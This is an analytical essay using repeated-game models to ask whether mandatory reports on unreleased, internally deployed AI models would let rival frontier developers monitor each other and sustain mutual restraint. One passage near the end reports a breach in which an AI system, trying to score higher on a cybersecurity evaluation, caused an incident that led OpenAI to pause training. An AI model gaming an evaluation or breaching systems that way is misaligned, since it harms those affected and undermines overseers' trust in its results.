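# Mandatory reporting on unreleased AI models as a way for rival developers to monitor each other

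## Unreleased models and why restraint between rivals depends on seeing them

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of these developers to report on such models to public authorities. The laws address catastrophic risk, but the reports might also help rival developers monitor each other. A developer that would slow down if its competitors did the same needs a way to know whether they have, and their unreleased models are the hardest part of their work to see.

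### What internal deployment is

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters on large amounts of data, tests its capabilities and behaviour, and releases it by giving customers or the public access. Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, without giving outsiders access. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it by this exclusivity in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early primer on the subject. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also distinguish it from development, because an internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value. For example, an engineer who scores a model on a coding benchmark is testing it, but having the same model write code for the company's next training run is internal deployment.

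In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic's staff worked with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview while the company was still developing it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's task as the test instead of exclusivity. It includes any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This broader definition also matters to rivals, because a company can run a released model internally with more computing power or fewer restrictions, and nobody outside can tell. The narrower definition still isolates the harder case, where competitors may not know that the model exists.

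Companies also set up internal models differently from released ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. A model with those permissions can speed up work on its successor, so it can help a company get ahead of its rivals even if it is never sold. Stix and colleagues expect this to make companies less willing to release their best systems, since release would give competitors the same research tool.

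### How long outsiders wait

The best-documented interval is that of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran a 24-hour alignment review to check whether the model might damage internal systems, then released an early version internally on February 24, 2026. It announced the model on April 7, so the observation delay, the time before a rival learns of a hidden step, was six weeks. Even then, with no date for general release, it gave access only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

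Older cases are less clear. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, and suggests that such periods have since become shorter. Its example is GPT-5, with three weeks of outside testing. That is how long METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access before release. OpenAI may have used the model for longer, so the example is weak evidence of a trend.

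In a more recent case, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plans to release it. Axios's source was Anthropic's own risk report, which came out on August 14, 2026 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Model 2 was in use by July 15, competitors learned of it at least a month after Anthropic began using it.

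It is hard to say how much of a lead Model 2 represented. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher than the earlier Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress, and guesses that this understates the difference. Even with access to the report, outsiders disagree about what the model means for the race.

Developers may keep more of their models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported worries among staff at both companies that some unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it also means there is no release from which competitors can learn what the company has.

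### The developers' problem as a repeated game

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose in every period whether to race or hold back. Racing means developing at full speed. Holding back, which economists have begun to call pacing, means developing no faster than safety measures advance. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs per period, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
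|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B. In a single period of this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains the economics behind such payoffs. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe when labs race with the probability under a common rule. Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference to the contest for commercial leadership if full-speed development would bring a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it would bring a 25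 percent chance. The rest comes from the risk that each lab imposes on the others.

Repetition changes the calculation, because B can make its later behaviour depend on what A does now. Suppose both follow a trigger strategy: hold back until there is evidence that the other has raced, and race from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next period relative to the present one. If A sticks to the plan, it gets 2 in every period, which is worth

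2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A races now and B sees it, A gets 3 once and 1 in every later period:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what A gains by racing first. The denominator is how much better off A is racing alone than racing when B also races. B's threat to respond is credible because racing is B's best reply once it expects A to race. Each developer therefore holds back, without a signed agreement, because it expects that racing would lead the other to race too.

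δ depends on the chance that there will be a next period worth competing in, as well as on interest rates, so it can fall below the threshold of one half even when a period is only a few months. A developer that thinks there is a 60 percent chance of the contest being settled within the current period has a δ of at most 0.4. Holding back is then worth about 3.3 and racing about 3.7, so restraint fails even with full visibility. The example also favors restraint by assuming that A's advantage vanishes as soon as B responds, when a real technical lead can last.

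The same logic holds in richer models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Going beyond what safety research can handle creates a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits. As long as that hazard stays below a ceiling, a trigger strategy can sustain permanent pacing between firms that start level if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much to each firm as racing together. This result assumes each firm sees the other's capability at every moment.

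Rival developers may face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), when the danger is high relative to the profit from further scaling, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. This matches what the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 about being willing to pause if others would. The temptation to cheat is weaker here, but a firm that wants to stop when its rival does still has to find out that the rival has stopped. If that news travels too slowly, the model has equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

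The calculation is an example of a general result called the folk theorem. If players meet repeatedly, care enough about the future and can see what the others did, then almost any division of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can last as an equilibrium. In the table, a developer can secure 1 by racing. Restraint at 2 each therefore qualifies, as does taking turns racing, which averages close to 1.5 each. Perpetual racing is also an equilibrium, so the theorem gives no reason to think that rivals will settle on mutual restraint by themselves.

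### What each developer can see

The condition δ ≥ 1/2 assumes perfect monitoring, in which each developer immediately and accurately sees what the other has done. Model releases come close to this, because competitors can test a new model the day it goes on sale, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it.

Under imperfect monitoring, competitors cannot observe each other's actions fully and promptly. The monitoring is public when all of them see the same noisy or late signal and know that the others see it too. For example, members of a cartel may be unable to observe each other's output but can all see the market price. Anthropic's August report was a public signal about Model 2, but it was a month old and open to interpretation. If such signals are good enough, rivals can sustain restraint because they can all base their behaviour on the same information.

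Monitoring is private when each developer has only its own evidence about its rivals, such as a remark from a new recruit or an estimate of how much computing power a rival is buying. Suppose A hears from a recruit that B is running a far stronger model internally, and starts racing in response. B does not know what A heard, so if it was in fact holding back, it thinks A has started racing unprovoked and races too. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to ignore the rumour. But once B realises that A ignores rumours, B has less reason to hold back. Fairly good private information can therefore support less restraint than a mediocre signal that both sides share.

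The argument fails when a model is fully hidden. If B never learns that A is racing, B keeps holding back, and A gets 3 in every period instead of 2, so A does better by racing at any value of δ. At δ = 0.9, well above the threshold, secret racing is worth 30 to A and restraint 20. B has the same incentive. Since neither has grounds to believe that the other is holding back, both race, and each ends up with 10.

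The fall in B's payoff from 2 to 0 may not alert it in time, because with AI models the loss comes late. A model takes no customers from B while it stays internal. B eventually faces a better product built with the hidden model's help, but from outside that looks much like the product of good research done at an acceptable pace. Kwon and Casper make the corresponding point about oversight: released systems generate user reports, independent analysis and press coverage, whereas information about internal ones gets out only when the company chooses.

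Visible restraint can also mislead. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Competitors could see the delay, but not whether OpenAI had slowed its use of the model in its own research, which is what matters for the race.

### From event to response

A reporting rule can substitute for direct observation only if several steps all happen. When a developer starts using a much stronger model internally, for example, someone has to assess this change and report the assessment to a recipient. A rival then has to learn something from the report and respond in a way the first developer could have foreseen. The prospect of that response is what deters the first developer. If the rival is too far behind to speed up, or would race whatever the report contained, even a perfect report doesn't change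 the first developer's incentives.

Delays add up along this chain and information is lost, as a pilot exercise in early 2026 shows. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts could appear, and METR then wrote a public report. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16 and the public report came out on May 19, so the information was between nine and thirteen weeks old by then. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving disclosures. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which a competitor would look for, though this is understandable in a voluntary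 scheme that depends on goodwill.

Information useful to rivals can also be lost at the assessment stage. The template that Delaney and colleagues propose for internal-use reports covers whether a model or an insider would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm, whereas a competitor wants to know how fast the other company is moving. The two overlap, since "means" includes scores on tests of AI research ability, but a rival could still learn little about the company's pace from a report that assesses danger well.

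Whether a report encourages restraint between rivals depends most on who receives it. A regulator that receives a report can ask questions, demand changes or impose penalties, depending on its powers. Fear of the state can then restrain a developer even if its competitors know nothing. Tacit restraint depends on the developer's fear of its rival, so the rival has to learn of the event, and the developer has to know that it will. The periodic summaries of internal-use risk that California requires are confidential, so they do not reach competitors by themselves.

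Developers and regulators have serious reasons to keep such reports closed. Delaney and colleagues want details of safeguards against insiders kept in a confidential annex, because publishing them would show a malicious employee how to get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level summaries and send sensitive material to regulators or to third parties under non-disclosure agreements, partly because news of a large shift of computing power to internal use might push competitors to speed up. Their precaution makes monitoring harder, because the details most likely to alarm a rival are often those that rivals need for a trigger strategy.

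A developer can inform a competitor of its lead without handing over the technology. In one version of Gan's model, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, and the labs slow to the pace they would choose together because none of them can get ahead. A report that a lead exists, by contrast, keeps the leader's secrets and relies on the rival's reaction. It could be limited to the fact that a model above some level of capability is in internal use, and the date that use began. If a regulator keeps this information to itself, a developer that is holding back still has to guess whether a rival has such a model.

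## How long a hidden lead can last before restraint breaks down

A developer that races in secret can expect its rival to find out eventually. Whether that prospect deters the developer depends on how large a lead it can build first and what the lead is worth once the rival responds. The simple repeated game cannot answer this, because in that game the lead disappears as soon as the rival reacts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let capability accumulate, so that a lead lasts, and derive the longest observation delay at which restraint survives.

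### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The model has two firms, 1 and 2. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability A grows at that speed. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that paces develops at speed g, which keeps its capability at the threshold.

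Firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0,

and firm 2's profit is the mirror image. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance together, both profits grow at rate α − β. Development itself costs nothing. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, which has to exceed α − β for the sums to be finite.

The danger depends only on the capability of the more advanced of the two firms. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a disaster hazard λ, which may be constant or rise with how far the firm is above the threshold.

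### Three regimes

Suppose first that the firms see each other's capability at all times and that λ is constant. Pacing together forever is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] per unit of current profit, because profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any risk. Racing together is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ], because profits grow at the full rate α − β but may end at any moment. Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

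The left-hand side is the hazard both firms take on by racing, and the right-hand side is the extra growth they get in return.

The upper cutoff comes from a different comparison, made by a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from 1 to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress no longer depends on what the leader does. But it escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing down for a while is therefore worthwhile when λ > (1 − g)α.

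| Disaster hazard | Pacing together forever | Always racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value. The equilibria here are Markov perfect, meaning each firm's plan depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, and is a best reply from every possible position, including those never reached in play.

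In the middle regime, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a firm on the threshold has a small lead. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader does best to pace and let it catch up. If the rival will race regardless, pacing to let it catch up is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races, although the difference is only about 1.5 percent.

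Perfect visibility can also help firms cooperate by taking turns racing, which earns both more than pacing but exposes them to a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. With a constant hazard in the middle regime and r + λ < α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms alternate, one racing while the other waits, and both race forever if either departs from the schedule.

### What a hidden lead is worth

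Now suppose each firm sees its rival's capability only as it was L units of time ago, and that both have been pacing until time 0. Each follows a trigger strategy in which restraint means advancing at speed g.

If firm 1 starts racing at time 0, firm 2 notices nothing until time L. Firm 1 gains 1 − g on it per unit of time, so its lead at discovery is L(1 − g). Firm 2 then races too, but neither firm can go faster than 1, so the gap never closes. Per unit of profit at the start, and leaving out profits that the firm can no longer affect, the deviation is worth

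B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp[−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)] ds + exp[β(1 − g)L] · ∫_L^∞ exp[−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)] ds,

where Λ(s) is the hazard that firm 1 has accumulated after racing for a time s.

The first term covers the period before discovery. Firm 1's own progress raises its profit at rate α, while firm 2's slower progress lowers it at only βg. The second term covers the period after discovery, when both firms race and growth falls to α − β. The factor exp[β(1 − g)L] remains because firm 2 is permanently less capable than if it had raced from the beginning. Firm 1 keeps that advantage until a disaster ends the game.

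The alternative is to keep pacing, which is worth

P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

B(0) is simply the value of racing together, and B rises with L. In the middle regime B(0) is no higher than P(0), and a long enough delay pushes B above it. There is therefore one delay L* at which

B(L*) = P(0),

and pacing is an equilibrium if and only if L ≤ L*. (When the hazard varies, this result also requires that its maximum stay below the upper cutoff.)

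In the other two regimes, the length of the delay does not affect whether restraint is possible. Below the lower cutoff, firms do better racing together than pacing, so no delay is short enough to sustain restraint. Above the upper cutoff, a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never found out, because racing would endanger its own profits. The simple repeated game gets this last case wrong because in that game, perfectly hidden racing is always profitable.

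The threat behind the trigger strategy is also credible in the middle regime when the hazard is constant. After a discovery, each unit of capability that firm 2 gives up lowers the logarithm of its profit by α and its accumulated hazard by at most λ/(1 − g), which is less than α. Firm 2 therefore wants to race regardless of what it believes about firm 1's further hidden progress. Private rumours make rivals second-guess each other, and the firms avoid this here only because the delayed information is exact.

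### A worked example

Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and let the hazard be constant above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and P(0) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The two integrals simplify to

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − exp[−(1.5 + λ)L] · [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Setting this equal to 0.4 and solving for L gives

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ).

| λ | Longest tolerable delay L* | Value of racing at a delay of 0.5 | Value of racing at a delay of 0.3 | Can the firms sustain pacing, worth 0.4? |
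|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.444 | 0.427 | At neither delay |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.410 | 0.396 | Only at 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.395 | 0.382 | At both delays |

These numbers come from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with illustrative inputs, and are not estimates for real companies. The delays should not be read as months. At r = 3, a profit one unit of time away counts for only 5 percent of a profit today, and a hazard of 0.8 means a 55 percent chance of disaster within one unit. Doubling α, β, r and λ together would halve every L* in the table. At λ = 0.8, L* is about the time a racing firm would need to double its profit if its rival stood still, a comparison that doesn't depend on the units.

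Cutting the delay from 0.5 to 0.3 changes the outcome only in the middle row. It changes the outcome for hazards between about 0.77 and 0.87, a fairly narrow part of the range from 0.5 to 1 in which delay matters. At λ = 0.8, racing is worth 2.5 percent more than pacing with the longer delay and 1 percent less with the shorter one. These differences are small enough that a firm that slightly misjudges the hazard could choose either.

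Faster safety research can do more to sustain pacing than a shorter delay. When g is 1/2 and the hazard is 0.6, neither delay in the table is short enough. If g rises to 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so the same hazard is above the upper cutoff and the firms can sustain pacing even if they never learn anything about each other. Pacing also slows them less, to three quarters of full speed instead of half.

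Laboratory evidence suggests that the speed of response affects cooperation, though it comes from a game without lasting leads. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs of students played prisoner's dilemmas lasting 60 seconds. Once behavior had settled, mutual cooperation averaged close to 80 percent when players could see and answer each other's moves almost instantly. It averaged about 30 percent when the game was split into eight subperiods and players saw each other's moves only at the end of each one, and zero when they saw them only at the end of the game. In further sessions with between two and 60 subperiods, cooperation fell almost linearly as the subperiods grew longer.

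A gradual decline can be consistent with a sharp cutoff at L* if the cutoff differs between pairs of players. The results with eight subperiods roughly fit this explanation. Nearly half of the games had no mutual cooperation, while in about a third the players cooperated at least three quarters of the time. For the same reason, a regulator that doesn't know λ should expect a shorter delay to improve the odds of restraint somewhat, without knowing whether it will change the behavior of any particular pair of developers.

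### What a reporting mandate changes

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a single lag determines both when rivals can see an internal AI model and when it is deployed and starts to create profit and risk. A reporting mandate would separate these two events, since rivals could learn of an AI model while it was still internal.

Let D be the deployment delay and L the observation delay. Capability that a firm develops at time s affects profits at time s + D, whether the firm is pacing or racing. This multiplies the value of both plans by the same factor, exp(−rD), and profits before D come from models that already exist. D therefore cancels out when the firm compares the two plans, as the single lag does in Fudenberg and Koh's proof. The time at which firm 2 changes its speed does not cancel out, and it depends on what firm 2 can see, so the L in B(L) is the observation delay.

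A mandate thus lowers L and makes secret racing less valuable if its information reaches rivals, but a report that stays with a regulator does not change L. Lowering L in this way leaves P(0), L* and the two cutoffs unchanged. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company).

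L also starts before the event that a law requires developers to report. It runs from when a developer speeds up, through training and internal testing, to when its rival speeds up in turn. In the model, firm 2 can change speed instantly, but a real company has to move staff and computing power first, and the leader keeps gaining in the meantime. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on the day it began using it internally, rivals would have known six weeks sooner, but they would still have learned nothing about the work that came before.

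D cancels only if risk begins at deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, which may describe a dangerous internal model better. A racing firm would then risk its existing profits for a time D before it earned anything extra, so racing would be less attractive and firms could tolerate a longer observation delay. But an internal model can also speed up research on its successor. The leader might then exceed the speed limit assumed for both firms, and its lead would keep growing after discovery instead of staying at L(1 − g). It is unclear which effect is larger.

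As in the simple repeated game, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every L, so even an immediate and perfectly accurate report would not rule it out. If the two firms start level and firm 2 will race regardless, slowing down would reduce firm 1's profit without making the world safer, because firm 2 alone would then determine the hazard.

This holds even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. The result that always racing is no longer an equilibrium there relies on the stricter Markov concept, which also requires the plan to be a best reply when one firm is ahead. The result about hidden capabilities uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no firm could gain by changing its plan from the level start. Reporting can therefore make restraint possible without making it happen. The firms in the model are also already pacing when the clock starts. Anthropic's chief executive saw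 a different starting point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for pacing because he was convinced that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up.

### How far the assumptions hold

The result on delay applies to firms that start level. If one firm is behind and the two can see each other, the follower in the pacing equilibrium races until it catches up. The leader waits if its lead is small and safety is not too far behind, but it races forever if safety is far behind. A trailing developer moving at full speed has therefore not necessarily departed from the equilibrium. To judge whether it has, a competitor would need to know how capable the hidden model is as well as how fast the company is progressing.

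*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Neither the maximum risk nor participants' attitudes to risk had the predicted effects. In exploratory analyses, participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Those who began unsafely also tended to continue that way.

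The evidence that players reacted to an opponent's unsafe move, the kind of reaction a trigger strategy needs, was stronger than the evidence that they reacted to being ahead or behind. The effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions and not significant in the other. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when a disaster would ruin both players.

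The number of firms matters too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. With several competitors, a mandate shortens the time a lead can stay hidden only for the companies it covers. Two developers might watch each other closely and still race because of a third that neither can see.

**Both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is**, and so what pacing requires. Research on climate agreements suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, shows that if countries know the threshold for catastrophe, and avoiding the catastrophe is valuable enough, they only have to coordinate on staying below the threshold. If the threshold is uncertain, each country's contribution changes the odds of catastrophe only a little, and coordination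 normally collapses.

Experiments support this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes earlier work by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a loss. When players knew that the threshold was 150, 80 percent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40 percent did, and with a range of 140 to 160, none did. In Hurlstone and colleagues' own experiment, a warning halfway through narrowed the range. Narrowing it to within 10 percent of the expected threshold helped, though not reliably, and narrowing it to within 30 percent was not enough.

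Barrett's result does not carry over directly, because the countries in his model play only once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can retaliate, and pacing can be an equilibrium for them even if the hazard starts at zero and rises smoothly from the threshold. But retaliation requires a line that both firms recognise, since otherwise one firm's pacing looks like racing to the other. A reporting rule might provide that line by naming a capability level at which internal use must be reported, even if nobody knows whether danger begins exactly there.

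In the model, each firm learns everything the other has done, without error, after a fixed delay L. Cooperation does not generally require the delay to be fixed. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to information that arrives after random lags and, in one of its settings, to cases where some information never arrives. But in an ordinary repeated game, late discovery does not leave the cheater with a permanent lead.

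The worked example can be used to estimate how complete the reports would have to be. Suppose λ = 0.8 and a report reveals a hidden lead after 0.3 units of time if it works, while the rival finds out at 0.5 if it doesn't. Reports must then work at least 71 percent of the time to bring the expected value of secret racing down to 0.4. A rule that works in most cases, but less often than that, would fail to sustain restraint.

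The risk of a disaster deters a firm only to the extent that it threatens the firm's own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster would end both firms' profits entirely, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. The accidents so far have been much smaller and have partly harmed outsiders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, in which an AI system was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, led OpenAI to pause its model training.

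A pause like that costs a developer far less than losing all future profits would, so such accidents add little to the λ in its calculation. If a developer expected nothing worse, it could easily be below the lower cutoff. It would then race no matter how quickly its rivals learned of its models, unless it gave weight to harms that fall on others.

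## How accurate a self-written report must be

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms receive information late, but it is accurate. A report that an AI company writes about itself can be both late and wrong. It can falsely alarm rivals by indicating that the company is racing when it is holding back, or falsely reassure them by indicating the reverse. Both errors weaken restraint, but a one-percentage-point increase in the rate of false alarms does more damage than the same increase in the rate of false reassurance.

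### Errors in the repeated game

The payoffs are the same as in the simple repeated game. Each developer gets 2 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The developers can no longer see each other's conduct, and, as before, the losses from a rival's hidden racing come too late to serve as a warning. After each period, both developers see the same report, which is either good or bad. A bad report appears with probability p when both held back and with probability q when one raced. The developers hold back until the first bad report and race forever afterward.

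Let V be the value of restraint and W = 1/(1 − δ) the value of permanent racing. Restraint pays 2 now, and the next period brings either more restraint or the start of the race:

V = 2 + δ[(1 − p)V + pW].

Since W = 1 + δW, subtracting W from both sides gives

V − W = 1/[1 − δ(1 − p)].

This difference is what the developers lose when a bad report appears. A developer that races for one period gains 3 − 2 = 1 and raises the probability of that loss from p to q. It therefore holds back if

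δ(q − p)(V − W) ≥ 1.

Substituting for V − W gives δ(q − p) ≥ 1 − δ(1 − p), and so

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2p).

If a developer gains nothing by racing for one period and then returning to the plan, it also gains nothing by deviating for longer, so checking a single period is enough.

| Report | p | q | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Shows racing half the time | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
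| Shows racing a tenth of the time | 0.05 | 0.1 | None below 1 |

The top row repeats the condition for perfect observation. In the bottom row, the formula gives 1, a level of patience that no developer reaches, so restraint fails.

The probability p counts twice because a false alarm both makes a bad report weaker evidence of racing and shortens the cooperation that a developer would protect by holding back. If the report in the bottom row never produced a false alarm, a δ of 0.91 would be enough, even though the report would still miss nine in ten cases of racing. With these payoffs, restraint is possible only if q is more than twice p. If the payoff for racing alone were 4 instead of 3, q would have to be more than three times p.

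False alarms reduce the payoff from restraint even when restraint can still be sustained. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, V is 16.9, compared with 20 without false alarms, which is equivalent to receiving 1.69 in every period instead of 2. The first false alarm comes after 20 periods on average, or five years if reports are quarterly.

False alarms also become more common as more companies report. Suppose each developer's report falsely indicates racing 5 percent of the time and detects actual racing half the time. With two developers, at least one false alarm appears in about 10 percent of periods, and restraint needs a δ of 0.75. With five, at least one appears in 23 percent of periods, and restraint needs a δ of 0.88 if the payoffs stay the same. A 5 percent error rate is not especially pessimistic for AI, given that outsiders who had read Anthropic's risk report could not agree on how far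 ahead Model 2 was.

### Racing for a while instead of forever

Permanent racing is a harsh response to what may be a mistake. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a milder response. In its model, cartel members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which can fall either because a member overproduces or because demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete normally for a fixed time before restricting output again.

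The same idea works in the example. Suppose p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and a bad report starts K periods of racing, after which both developers hold back again. The condition for restraint becomes

δ(q − 2p)(1 − δᴷ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Three periods of racing are slightly too few for deterrence, but four are enough, and restraint is then worth 1.87 per period instead of 1.69. A shorter punishment reduces the loss from false alarms, but it never makes restraint possible for less patient developers, because the left-hand side is largest when the racing lasts forever.

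In Green and Porter's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so when the price falls, every firm knows that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, firms could overproduce without risk and would stop limiting their output. In Green and Porter's example, a trade association circulates weekly prices. The price falls below the level that triggers a price war in 2.5 percent of normal weeks, or about once a year, and each war lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail-freight cartel of the 1880s.

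For AI developers, the equivalent of a price war would be a burst of racing that both sides know nobody provoked. A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but after four periods of racing the developers have systems too capable for safety research to handle, and they would have to pause before pacing could work again. Temporary punishment therefore loses part of its advantage, and a developer might reasonably doubt that its rival would carry it out.

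Green and Porter also assume that the industry is stable over time, which AI is not. They accept that firms could arrive at such a scheme tacitly, but find it more natural to assume an explicit agreement because the scheme is fairly complicated to coordinate. Without an agreement, two AI developers would each have to guess what the other counts as a bad report and how long the response will last.

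### Better reports and rarer reports

More accurate reports help in this setting. *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Kandori, 1992) proves that the set of payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium expands when the quality of the signal improves. By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, which the proof uses, one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. For example, the report that shows racing half the time is better than the one that shows it a tenth of the time, because randomly turning 84 percent of the first report's bad versions into good ones, and 4 percent of its good versions into bad ones, produces the second.

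*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes the intuition that players with a better signal can always agree to act on a noisier version of it. This works only if the signal is public, because nobody can make a company act on a noisier version of something that only it knows.

Reporting more often can hurt cooperation. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separate three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: lowering the interest rate, shortening the time for which players are committed to an action, and shortening the lag before they see accumulated information. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two changes hurt it when the interest rate is already low.

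Restraint was impossible in the example with p = 0.05 and q = 0.1. Suppose the developers instead see two periods' reports together, and race only if both are bad. If errors are independent, a false alarm occurs with probability 0.0025 per pair of periods. Racing in one of the two periods doubles this to 0.005. The evidence against a developer that races once is no stronger than before, but a single threat now deters racing in both periods, so the developers suffer the harm from false alarms once per pair instead of once per period. Restraint becomes possible if δ is at least 0.9988.

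That is extreme patience. At δ = 0.9 the same plan fails even with the report that shows racing half the time, because two bad reports in a row are too rare to deter anyone. Fudenberg and Koh's L* also counts against a longer interval, which gives a hidden lead more time to grow.

The plan also depends on nobody knowing halfway through whether the first report was good. A developer that knew it was good could race in the second period without risk, since the two reports could no longer both be bad. A company that writes its own reports has a good idea of what they will contain, so the argument for less frequent reporting applies better to information that an outsider gathers and releases later than to self-written reports.

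### Why the author may lie

So far p and q have been fixed, which assumes that developers can't choose what their reports say. But a bad report starts a race, which hurts the developer that wrote it, whether or not it has been racing. If developers could write whatever they liked, none would file a bad report. Both p and q would then be 0, and the condition would require δ ≥ 1.

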